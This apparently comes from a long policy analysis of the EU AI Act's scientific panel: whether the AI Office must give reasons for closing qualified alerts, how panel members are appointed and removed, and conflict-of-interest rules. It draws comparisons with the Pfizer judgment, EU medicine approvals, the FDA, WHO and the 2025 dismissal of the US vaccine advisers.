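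The drafters may not have thought to require reasons for closing an alert, or they may have worried that giving reasons would reveal an ongoing investigation or something a company had disclosed in confidence. But panel members must sign confidentiality declarations, and the drafters did require reasons for refusing requests for documents, even though the same worry applies there.

### Weak duties at WHO and the FDA

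WHO tells member states and the public both the committee's views and the Director-General's decision, according to a WHO presentation (2023) that uses the 2022 mpox outbreak as its example. Outsiders could therefore see that Tedros had declared the mpox emergency without his committee's support, and he explained why. But a less forthcoming Director-General could publish a committee's views without answering them, and in practice nobody could take him to court over it.

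A judge can set aside an FDA decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the US law on how federal agencies make decisions. The FDA may go against a committee's vote, but it must reasonably explain its decision. A company could cite a favourable vote to argue that the agency had ignored something important. But judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the FDA on science, so a company will often do better to run another trial than to sue.

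This protection also mainly helps companies, which can challenge the refusal of a drug in court. Doctors and patients who think the FDA has approved a useless drug will usually struggle to show that the approval injured them, as they must to sue. The three advisers who resigned over the approval of aducanumab would have had little chance of challenging it in court.

### The Commission's duty on medicines

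The Commission works under a much stricter rule when it decides whether a medicine may go on sale throughout the EU. Under *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), the company first applies to the European Medicines Agency, where a scientific committee has 210 days to give an opinion. The agency forwards the final opinion to the Commission with a report on the committee's reasons, and the Commission has 15 days to draft a decision. If the draft differs from the opinion, Article 10 requires the Commission to attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences".

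The draft then goes to the company and the member states, which normally have 22 days to comment in writing. If the Commission thinks their comments raise important new scientific questions that the agency has not addressed, it sends the application back to the agency.

The timing gives this duty much of its strength. The Commission has to explain itself before the decision is final, to governments that can still object and to a company that can prepare a lawsuit. It also cannot avoid the duty by delaying, since the regulation sets deadlines and the medicine cannot go on sale without a decision. An AI model, by contrast, stays on sale if the AI Office does nothing about an alert, so one might expect the law to demand at least as good an explanation for inaction.

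The EU is replacing the 2004 regulation. The new laws enter into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). They apply only from 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

### The Pfizer judgment

EU judges have imposed a similar duty where the legislation did not spell one out. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), decided by the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, so that doctors could no longer rely on virginiamycin and related antibiotics.

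*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes how the Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion after Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed. In July 1998 the committee concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban and that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Within days Denmark produced a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread to humans. The committee replied that the study added nothing new. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued over the ban.

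Pfizer argued that the Council's conclusions diverged from the committee's. The court rejected this argument because the committee's job was to analyse the facts so that others could make an informed decision, and the Council did not have to agree with it. But the court held that an institution that disregards a scientific opinion must explain why and give specific reasons that respond to the committee's findings. Its statement must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this standard, partly because it had relied mainly on material that the committee had analysed.

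The court also limited the reasons an institution could give for rejecting expert advice. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the ban was meant to protect human health. The institutions could therefore reject the advice only for that purpose.

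The court in *Pfizer* also refused to treat the committee's brief dismissal of the rat study as a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own rules of procedure. An alert from the EU panel has to contain reasons, so it would meet the first requirement. But the panel has published no rules of procedure, and a company could use *Pfizer* to argue that an alert adopted without such rules deserves little weight.

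### Whether the judgment covers a closed alert

*Pfizer* seems at first to apply to the panel's alerts. An alert is a reasoned opinion from independent experts appointed under EU law to give it, and when the AI Office closes one without acting, it has usually disagreed with them about something. Applied literally, *Pfizer* would require the AI Office to reply at a scientific level comparable to the panel's.

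One difficulty with applying *Pfizer* here is that the Council had been more cautious than its scientists, whereas an AI Office that closes an alert is being less cautious than its own. The court relied on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before the science is settled. The argument for requiring reasons is arguably stronger when the regulator is the less cautious one, since a mistake would leave the public exposed to a danger that experts had pointed out, but the court did not have to consider that situation.

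A bigger difficulty is that the Council's ban changed the law, while closing an alert changes nobody's rights or duties. EU courts generally review only acts with legal effects. *Mowi Poland v European Commission* (2026), a commentary on a recent food-safety case, describes how the Commission and France disputed whether the case was admissible. The court heard it partly because the measure directly affected the applicant by imposing new obligations, which closing an alert does not do.

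It is also unclear who would sue if the AI Office closed an alert. The provider would welcome the closure, and the panel's members would have lost only their time. A member state would have the best chance, because the EU treaties let governments challenge an act without showing that it affects them individually. It would first have to find out that the alert existed, and then persuade the court that closing it has legal effects.

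The most promising argument that the AI Office must give reasons may rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights rather than on *Pfizer*. The Charter obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and Article 19 describes the AI Office as taking "a decision" on each alert. The AI Office could answer that the Charter protects people affected by a decision, and that the panel is only an adviser. The AI Office probably ought to give reasons under these principles, but it is doubtful that anyone could force it to.

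A provider that considers an alert unfair is in a similar position. The alert does not oblige it to do anything, and the AI Office may still close the matter. A court would therefore probably regard the alert as a preparatory act, which nobody can challenge separately from any decision it leads to. The provider would have to wait for a binding decision, such as a designation, and dispute the alert's science when challenging that decision.

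The Commission could not then defend itself merely by saying that it had followed its experts. The Court of First Instance once annulled Commission decisions against certain appetite suppressants, although a scientific committee's opinion supported the decisions. The committee had used the same data for an earlier opinion, and its view of what risks were acceptable had not changed. (A higher court later upheld the annulment on a different ground, that the Commission had lacked the power to make the decisions.) If the AI Office closed one alert and then acted on a second that rested on the same tests, the provider would ask what had changed.

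An official who is unsure about an alert is legally safer closing it, because a measure against a provider can be challenged in court and the closing of an alert almost certainly cannot.

### Whether the AI Office should have to explain itself

The obvious remedy is to require the AI Office either to launch a measure or to give the panel written reasons for not doing so. The Commission could probably add this duty to its own implementing regulation without amending the AI Act.

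EU financial law has a precedent. The European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole, can issue warnings and recommendations. Authorities that receive a recommendation must report what they have done about it or justify doing nothing. This duty does not cover warnings, presumably because a warning need not propose any action. An alert need not propose any either, which is another reason for the panel to recommend a measure when it sends one.

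Reasons would be valuable mainly because the panel could use them to decide what to do next. Suppose the AI Office had closed the hypothetical alert about the model that could break into hospital software. If officials thought the company's new safeguards were good enough, the members could test those safeguards. If officials thought attackers could write the same code without the model, the members could repeat their small experiment with more students. If the AI Office had nobody free to examine the model, more research would be pointless, but a member could offer to do the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. Without reasons, the members would have to guess, and some would reasonably conclude that another alert was not worth the effort.

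A duty to explain would also make it harder to close an alert for political reasons. An official who wants to avoid a quarrel with Washington can currently close one without writing to the panel. Inventing a technical reason for 60 specialists to read would be much more awkward.

The main objection is that such a duty would shift power to unelected experts. The court in *Pfizer* noted that the committee's members had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibilities, and held that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Segnana agrees that when the science is uncertain, scientists should not decide which risks society accepts. The legal scholars Weimer and Pisani read the judgment as a careful attempt to leave room for political discretion.

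A duty to explain would leave the decision with the AI Office but could still shift power to the experts in practice. The office's small safety team would have two weeks to write a rebuttal that satisfied some of the world's leading specialists, and sending the company a request for information might well be less work. Officials could then start acting on weak alerts to avoid the argument, and 31 scientists would in effect choose which companies the Commission investigated. Critics of science-based regulation have long complained that authorities defer to their experts in this way.

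This is a good reason not to require an answer at the *Pfizer* standard for every closed alert, but a much weaker reason not to require a page of explanation, which the AI Office could write from the evaluation it has to make anyway. Even if officials did act on a weak alert, they would usually start by asking questions, since the harsher measures have their own conditions. The Council was also able to overrule its scientists on virginiamycin despite having a duty to give reasons.

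The explanation would not always have to be scientific. The AI Office could accept everything in an alert and reply that it considered the risk tolerable, or that its staff had more urgent work on another model. Officials are entitled to make these political judgments. If they had to put them in writing, the panel would at least know whether the AI Office had disputed its evidence or had accepted it and chosen to tolerate the risk.

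## Who appoints, pays and dismisses the experts

The European Commission selects the panel's members, decides whether to renew their terms, pays them for some of their work and can dismiss them on certain grounds. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, is part of the Commission. It cannot stop the panel from sending an alert, but a member who hopes to stay on the panel has some reason not to annoy its officials. A more extreme case comes from the United States, where the health secretary dismissed an entire committee of vaccine advisers in 2025.

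### Selection and national quotas

The European Commission recruits the panel through a public call for applications. Its implementing regulation requires it to choose people with up-to-date expertise who are independent of AI companies and able to work impartially. The Commission also decides the size of the panel, up to 60 members, after consulting the AI Board.

The regulation also sets national quotas. The panel should have one to three nationals of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the non-EU members of the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members. The Commission may leave a country out if nobody suitable applies, or if including its candidate would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

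In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, blamed national governments for the quotas. The implementing regulation needed their approval, and he wrote that they used this to pressure the Commission. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the most advanced models. He also wrote that earlier EU expert groups had consisted of AI generalists, with mixed results. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and look for people who had tested the leading companies' models from outside, including some in their twenties and thirties.

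The Commission hardly used the exception. Its list of members includes at least one national of each of the 27 member states, and only Liechtenstein has none. But the minimum of one per country has probably done less harm than Zenner feared, because it depends on people's nationality, not on where they work. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz, and the other two work at Oxford and Cambridge. The panel also includes some of the outside testers Zenner asked for, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who each co-founded an organisation that tests other developers' models.

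The upper limits on members by nationality may matter more. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Sweden, already have the maximum of three members each, so a fourth candidate from any of them could not be appointed, however well qualified. Nationals of countries outside the EEA hold 11 of the 12 seats open to them, and only two of the 11 are American, although many leading developers are in the United States.

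The regulation justifies the quotas as a way to ensure fair geographical representation. National authorities can ask the panel for help, so each country benefits from having a member who knows its institutions. The quotas also make an alert harder to dismiss as one country's campaign against a foreign company. With the present membership, the 31 votes needed for an alert would have to come from people of at least 12 nationalities. Members sit in a personal capacity and no government can recall one, which should limit the risk that governments treat "their" expert as a delegate.

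### The Commission's hold over sitting members

The Commission can renew members' two-year terms any number of times, and the regulation gives no criteria for renewal. If the Commission dropped a member who had pushed for an unwelcome alert, it would be very hard to prove why. The Commission also sets the panel's size for each term, so it could drop several members at once by deciding that it needed fewer.

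A longer term without renewal would remove this worry. Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, for instance, serve eight years and cannot be reappointed. But short terms are easier to defend for this panel than for a central bank, because knowledge of AI dates quickly. Someone who understood the best models in 2026 may not understand those of 2034.

The Commission has much less freedom to dismiss members before their term ends. It may do so if they break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not because they disagreed with officials or voted for an alert. This protection is weakened because the AI Office itself can dismiss a member for breaking the independence rules, and the regulation provides no hearing or appeal. Members must declare any interest that "may reasonably be perceived to compromise" their independence, which is vague enough that an official looking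 for a pretext could probably find an omission in some member's declaration. The member could presumably challenge the dismissal in the EU courts, since it plainly changes their legal position, unlike the closing of an alert.

Members promise to answer messages and put in the necessary effort, but failing to do so is not a ground for dismissal, and the regulation sets no other penalty. This matters because a member who never replies has the same effect as one who votes against every alert.

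When the Commission removes an expert, it normally has to choose the replacement from a reserve list of people who met the criteria in the original call, so it cannot easily give the seat to a friend who never applied.

The AI Office also has a less visible influence through the Secretariat, which organises the panel's work, identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest, and monitors whether the panel follows its rules of procedure. Officials from the AI Office could therefore take part in deciding whether a member must stand aside from an alert addressed to the AI Office. The Joint Research Centre shares the Secretariat's work, but it is also part of the Commission. A small secretariat with its own budget and staff would be safer, but panel members have other jobs and need someone to run the panel, and the Commission already has the staff to do it.

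### Unpaid alerts

Under Article 9 of the regulation, the Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who start an alert on their own initiative are therefore unpaid, as are the colleagues who read the draft and vote. The Commission reimburses travel costs within its budget.

In the invented hospital software case, the security researcher and her two colleagues would have spent weeks unpaid, testing the model, drafting the alert and answering the AI Office's questions. If the AI Office then launched a measure, the Commission could presumably pay the rapporteur and two contributors who advised on it, even if none of them had worked on the alert.

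A fee for each alert would encourage weak alerts, and if officials decided which alerts deserved a fee, they could reward the convenient ones. Most members also have university salaries, which makes a fee less necessary. But their time is limited, and they will often choose a paid request from the AI Office over investigating a suspicion unpaid. The AI Office can thus influence what the panel looks at without forbidding anything. A fixed yearly fee for every member, whatever they worked on, would avoid this at a modest cost.

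### Alessandro Abate's two roles

The AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, also appears to be a member of the panel. The Commission announced his appointment as adviser on 31 July 2026, two months after naming him to the panel. His job is to support the office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The announcement describes the panel but doesn't mention that he is a member, and neither does the notice from his own university, the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

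The European Commission still listed Abate as a panel member on 5 November, without mentioning his other post. The list may be out of date, but the Commission does not appear to have announced that he has left the panel or explained how he combines the two roles.

The rules do not clearly forbid a panel member from also advising the AI Office. The European Commission's regulation bars members from working for AI companies but does not mention working for the office. But the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone in their panel work, and an adviser inside the office may well have to take some. If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether this could affect that person's current work for the panel and, if so, give the work to someone else, but no such rule covers a standing adviser.

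Abate has only one of 60 votes, so he is unlikely to decide whether an alert passes. More seriously, he could see a draft alert before the AI Office was meant to know of it, and later advise the office on whether to close it. This does not imply that he has acted improperly, and the panel may gain from having someone in the office who can explain its reasoning to officials. Standing aside from alerts would not fully solve the problem, because an abstention counts against an alert. It would be better if he left the panel and the Commission filled his seat from the reserve list.

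The Commission disclosed more about another adviser. When it made the Danish businessman Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for AI, it said it had checked him for conflicts of interest and that he would suspend his seat on a Google Cloud advisory board, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission ernennt erstmals KI-Sonderbeauftragten*. The Commission could publish a similar statement about Abate in a few lines.

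### Appointments at WHO and the FDA

WHO's Director-General has more discretion than the Commission. He appoints the experts on the roster and chooses each Emergency Committee from it. Every state can have one expert on the roster if it asks, but most have no right to a seat on a given committee. The Director-General also decides how long committee members serve. Because he chooses them after an outbreak has begun, he may already know what some of them think about it. The Commission, by contrast, had to appoint its panel without knowing which models would cause problems.

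Experts do not always agree with the official who appoints them. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general of the World Health Organization, chose the 2022 mpox committee, and most of its members reportedly opposed the emergency declaration he went on to make.

The FDA's leaders choose the agency's advisers, usually for overlapping terms of up to four years, so a new Commissioner inherits most of each committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the membership of such committees to be "fairly balanced" in terms of points of view and the work the committee does.

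### The dismissal of the US vaccine advisers

The same law covers the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which since 1964 has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations have unusual legal weight because most private insurers must cover a vaccine free of charge if the CDC has adopted ACIP's recommendation for it. Several public health programmes also rely on the committee's lists.

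On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee. He had called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He appointed the first replacements two days later. Selecting members had previously taken about two years, according to a federal judge's ruling in a later challenge to the new committee (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Kennedy also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups that review evidence for the committee.

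The new members soon changed the advice. In June they voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In September they stopped routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December they voted 8–3 to do much the same for hepatitis B vaccines in babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three changes.

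On 5 January 2026 the CDC, which is part of Kennedy's department, cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11 without involving the new advisers on its committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. The government argued that the new members had advanced degrees and a wide range of experience, and that the CDC could change its recommendations without consulting ACIP. On the second point, the judge asked the government's lawyer whether a court could review a recommendation to get an injection that causes measles, and he said it could not.

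Murphy ruled for the medical groups on most points on 16 March 2026. He found that only six of the committee's 15 members at the time appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines, and he had assumed without checking that the two newest were qualified. The committee was therefore probably not "fairly balanced". The ruling was preliminary, and it did not block Kennedy's May 2025 order that the CDC stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. The judge did not decide whether that order was lawful (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026).

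The ruling blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and suspended the committee's three votes and the January cuts. It did not bring back the 17 people he had dismissed. With almost no members able to serve, the committee stopped meeting.

In April the CDC published new terms for its vaccine advisory committee that let the health secretary select its members, including the chair and vice-chair, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*. Health secretaries could already appoint members, but they had usually filled seats in rotation, from nominations by scientific and medical organisations.

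The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the courts might block any new members too. One of the appeal judges complained that Murphy had not explained the legal basis for blocking the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

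Legal uncertainty is a weak excuse for leaving the committee empty. Experts told The Guardian that nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing qualified people by the proper procedure, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*. Demasi's *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* reports that Kennedy's department invited nominations on 30 October, with a deadline of 31 December, but did not say whether it would replace the whole committee.

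In August the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. ACIP has not recommended it, so private insurers do not have to pay for it, and some patients have paid for it themselves, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

An appointing authority can therefore do great damage even when it loses in court, because the judge could block unsuitable appointees but not choose better ones. Kennedy's defenders could fairly reply that voters elect governments partly to change policy, and that a new government should not have to keep its predecessor's advisers forever. Rotating seats let a new government replace advisers, though more slowly than Kennedy wanted.

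### Whether the Commission could do the same

The Commission could not lawfully copy Kennedy's method, because it would need grounds for dismissing each of the 60 members. It could try to change its own regulation first, but the member states would have to approve the change. Most of the governments that insisted on quotas would probably be reluctant to let the Commission remove their nationals at will.

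The Commission could replace the whole panel much more easily by waiting until mid-2028, when the first members' terms all end. Anyone who replaces a member before then serves only the rest of that term, so the Commission could appoint 60 new people at once without dismissing anybody. The quotas and selection criteria would still apply, but outsiders would struggle to enforce them. American medical groups could sue over ACIP, the US vaccine advisory committee, because US courts accept that an unbalanced committee harms those directly affected by its work. EU courts are stricter about who may bring a case, so a rejected applicant might have a chance but a civil society group probably would not. The Commission could reduce the risk of losing every member at once by replacing half of the panel each year, as long as it first gave some members a shorter or longer term.

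The Commission could also appoint the next panel late without bad intentions. It appointed the first one ten months after it had hoped to start relying on alerts, and the regulation sets no deadline for the second. When ACIP stopped working, Americans noticed because insurers and pharmacists were waiting for its votes. Nobody waits for a qualified alert in the same way, so a gap of several months in 2028 could pass with little public attention, even if a dangerous model came out during it.

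## Conflicts of interest among panel members

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. defended his dismissal of the US vaccine advisers by accusing them of serving the drug industry. Critics can accuse almost any group of specialists of the same thing, because the people who know most about an industry's products have often worked for its companies or taken their money. Such ties are especially hard to avoid among experts on the most advanced AI models. Few outsiders have examined one of these models before its release, and those who did usually needed the company's invitation. Other experts learned how the models work while employed by the companies that make them. University researchers may depend on companies for grants or free computing power.

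A financial tie doesn't prove that a panel member is biased, but it can push them toward or away from supporting an alert. A member whose laboratory relies on a company's grants might hesitate to vote for an alert about that company's model, while one with shares in a rival might be too eager to vote for it.

Before the Commission chose the members of the EU panel, Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser, argued that some ties to industry should be tolerated. He wrote that the best AI researchers often have such ties through grants, policy work or red-teaming contracts (paid work attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He saw no problem as long as a decent number of members had no ties and the panel as a whole was impartial.

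In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the European Commission, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted the Commission to appoint only people without conflicts. ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly, so officials could not manage the resulting conflicts. It thought the Commission could easily fill the panel with excellent academics whom the EU and its member states already fund, and that anyone else could join the Advisory Forum, where industry has seats.

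The EU's rules are closer to Zenner's view. They forbid current jobs and contracts with AI companies, and leave almost everything else to declarations and the judgement of officials.

### What Article 10 forbids

Under Article 10 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, a member must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during their term, "which could affect their independence". The last clause could mean that the rule covers only jobs and contracts that might affect a member's independence, or it could explain why the rule forbids all of them.

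The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) requires candidates to have no job or contract with any AI provider, both when they apply and throughout their term.

Taken literally, a total ban would be absurd, because it would exclude a researcher who pays for a chatbot subscription and so has a contract with the provider. The ban also covers providers of any AI system, even one unrelated to general-purpose models. A university that releases an AI system under its own name can be a provider, and its professors would then work for one. Officials therefore have to ask whether a contract could affect the member's independence, whatever the call says. In a dispute over a trivial contract, a sitting member could rely on the regulation, which has more legal force than the call.

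The more serious gap is that the ban applies to members personally and does not mention their employers' contracts. If a company pays an organisation like the ones Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave co-founded to run tests, the contract is with the organisation, so Article 10 does not clearly bar its founders or staff from the panel. Yet losing a large customer could hurt a founder far more than losing a small personal consulting fee.

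The ban also ends with the member's term. The regulation sets no waiting period before a former member may join an AI company, so someone could vote on an alert about a company one month and start work there the next. A long waiting period would deter the younger researchers Zenner wanted on the panel, who may well expect to work in industry. But the panel could at least require members to stand aside from matters involving a company once they begin discussing a job there.

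### What members must declare

The European Commission attached a declaration form to its call. The form covers current investments and most other ties from the previous five years. The table shows how the rules treat the most common ties to an AI company.

| Tie | EU rule |
|---|---|
| Current job | Forbidden |
| Current personal contract | Forbidden, at least if it could affect independence |
| Employer's contract with the company | Allowed; no specific question on the form |
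| Grant to the member or their research institution | Allowed; must declare |
| Past job or consultancy | Allowed; must declare |
| Shares | Allowed; must declare holdings above €10,000 or with at least 5% of votes |
| Close relative's interests | Allowed; must declare if they could seem to undermine independence |

Miles Brundage, one of the panel's two American members, worked at OpenAI until 2024. He would have had to declare that job, and he could not have joined the panel while he still held it. Past employment is probably among the less troubling ties, unless the person kept shares in the company. It can even help, since a former employee knows which internal documents to ask for. When the European Commission announced the panel, it listed industry among the members' fields of experience.

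The form handles some other ties poorly. The threshold for shares applies to each company separately, so a member with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would have €45,000 in the industry but would not have to list any of it under investments. Members must also declare support to the "research entity" they belong to. If that means a whole university, professors with no personal connection to a company might have to declare its grant to another department. The question about research support does not clearly cover fees for testing a model, because they are payment for a service. A founder of a testing organisation should still declare such fees under the final question, which covers anything else that could seem to undermine their independence, but a less careful founder could leave them out.

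The form does not require members to state amounts of money, apart from the threshold for shares. A €500 lecture fee and a €500,000 consulting contract could therefore look the same unless the member described them more fully.

Members must also declare positions from the previous five years in which they represented interests or "defended an opinion" on AI. Some members work for organisations with strong views about the technology. Mantas Mazeika, for example, works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. CAIS announced his appointment in *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). A company facing an alert might argue that such members had made up their minds before they saw the evidence.

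A person's beliefs about the dangers of AI are not enough reason on their own to exclude them from a panel. Most people who have studied these dangers closely have formed an opinion about them, and excluding them all would leave a panel of people who had paid little attention. An employer's interests are a better reason for caution, because a campaigning organisation may attract donations when a regulator confirms its warnings. An institute that argues the dangers are exaggerated may also attract donations when a regulator agrees with it.

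The members' declarations are on the European Commission's website, but the Commission promised in the call to use technical measures to keep them out of search results, so someone who searches for a member's name together with a company's may never find the relevant form. The Commission presumably wanted to protect the privacy of the members and of any relatives named on the forms. It could have left out the relatives' names and made the rest searchable.

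### How officials handle a declared tie

Article 68(4) of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the AI Office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts. Under the guidance attached to the declaration form, a declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If officials find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the person or appoint them with restrictions, such as barring them from certain meetings or votes. The Commission publishes the declarations but does not have to publish its decisions about them.

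The Commission checks for conflicts before it assigns a task, but not when members start an alert themselves. In the hospital software example, suppose the security researcher's laboratory had a large grant from a rival of the company whose model she tested. She would have had to declare the grant, but she could still have designed the tests and drafted the alert before any official considered whether the grant was a problem. The Secretariat, which manages conflicts, might not have known she was working on an alert.

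If a panel member has a grant from the company whose model is the subject of an alert, making her abstain from the vote would not remove her influence on the draft. Her abstention would also count against the alert. If 15 of the 60 members had to abstain because of their grants, the alert would probably still need 31 votes from the remaining 45, more than two thirds. A company could then make alerts about its own models less likely by funding many members' laboratories, without asking for anything in return. It would be better to keep members with such grants from drafting the alert but let most of them vote.

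A conflict of interest can also help a company challenge a decision in court. ICCL's letter cites *D&A Pharma*, a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found a conflict of interest among the experts consulted and, for that reason, annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise a medicine. If the Commission designated a model after an alert written by people with ties to a competitor, the provider would surely cite the same case. The Commission's own evaluation of the model would be a partial defence, because the decision would not rest on the alert alone.

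### The FDA's waivers

American law is stricter than the EU's rules in one respect. 18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that could affect their own financial interests, and it covers the FDA's outside advisers while they serve. An adviser's interests include those of their spouse, minor children, employer and any organisation with which they are negotiating a job. Someone whose employer earned money from testing a company's models would therefore probably have a conflict under this law if the matter could affect that income.

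The FDA can grant a waiver that lets someone with a conflict of interest take part if it decides that the need for the person's expertise outweighs the risk. It has to publish the waiver before the meeting, including the nature and size of the interest and its reasons for granting the waiver. Outsiders can therefore see what officials decided to do about the interest, whereas in the EU they can see only the interest itself.

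Waivers that let FDA advisers serve despite conflicts of interest have long been controversial. Congress limited their number in 2007, then removed the limit in 2012, partly because the FDA was struggling to fill its committees. Conflict-of-interest law mainly covers current financial interests. An adviser whose consulting job ended last year may have no financial stake in the result but still feel loyal to the company or hope for more work. The FDA can separately consider whether such ties look like a conflict.

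The non-voting industry representatives on many committees do not need waivers, because they openly speak for the industry. They give committees access to what companies know without claiming to be neutral. The EU panel has no such members, but it can hear from companies at its thematic hearings.

### Whether financial ties affect votes

Because FDA advisers vote publicly, researchers have been able to study whether those with conflicts of interest vote differently. Peter Lurie and several colleagues examined the agency's drug committees in a 2006 JAMA article. Most meetings included at least one adviser who had disclosed a conflict, but advisers very rarely stood aside. Excluding the votes of those with conflicts would have made the results less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed which side had the majority at any of them.

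In a 2014 article in the Milbank Quarterly, the economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that advisers with ties only to the company whose product was under review were more likely to vote in its favour. This tendency was strongest among those who had served on the advisory board of that company alone. Advisers who also had ties to its competitors showed no such tendency.

These results do not show that the money changed anyone's mind. Companies invite doctors who already like their drugs to join their advisory boards, and those doctors might have voted for the drugs anyway. But the FDA consults a committee to get an independent opinion, and it learns less from a supporter the company picked, whether or not the money influenced the vote.

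If the same pattern holds for AI, a researcher who tests models for several competing developers would be less worrying than one who works with a single company. This seems plausible, because a tester with several customers depends less on each of them. But the studies concerned votes on particular drugs, where one company usually gained from approval. AI developers also share some interests, such as avoiding strict regulation, and ties to all of them would not offset a bias in favour of the whole industry.

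### The 2009 influenza pandemic

WHO's difficulties after the 2009 influenza pandemic show that undisclosed ties can damage confidence in advice even if they do not affect the advice itself. Several governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, so manufacturers stood to earn a great deal from the declaration. The pandemic turned out to be milder than many had feared, and critics began to ask who had advised WHO.

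In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who helped write WHO's earlier guidance on preparing for a pandemic had done paid work for companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines. Some had declared these ties in their academic articles, but WHO had not published them with the guidance. WHO had also kept the names of its influenza Emergency Committee members secret, which it said protected them from outside pressure.

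Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, denied that commercial interests had played any part in her decisions. WHO released the committee members' names and declared interests only after the emergency ended in August 2010. An independent review reported to the member states in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's advice or decisions, but it criticised the secrecy about the committee's membership and recommended better disclosure of advisers' interests.

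The review was convincing on the declaration itself, because the virus had clearly spread around the world regardless of anyone's financial interests. Guidance on stockpiling drugs leaves more room for judgement, and a later inquiry would struggle to detect a small bias in it. The secrecy also hurt the advisers it was meant to protect, because those without ties could not prove it.

WHO now discloses committee members' interests before their meetings. The EU panel has been more open than WHO was in 2009, because its members' names and declarations are online while they are still serving.

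### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has faced a similar dispute this year. The UN's *Panel Members* lists people from the private sector as well as academics and officials.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the governments that created the panel did not settle how it should adopt its rules of procedure because they could not agree on detailed principles. The member states of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, decide such rules together, including those on conflicts of interest.

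The UN panel's preliminary report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report did not give the amounts or conditions of this funding or include declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence. They also thought the report's emphasis on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models matched the research agendas of some prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. The article disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

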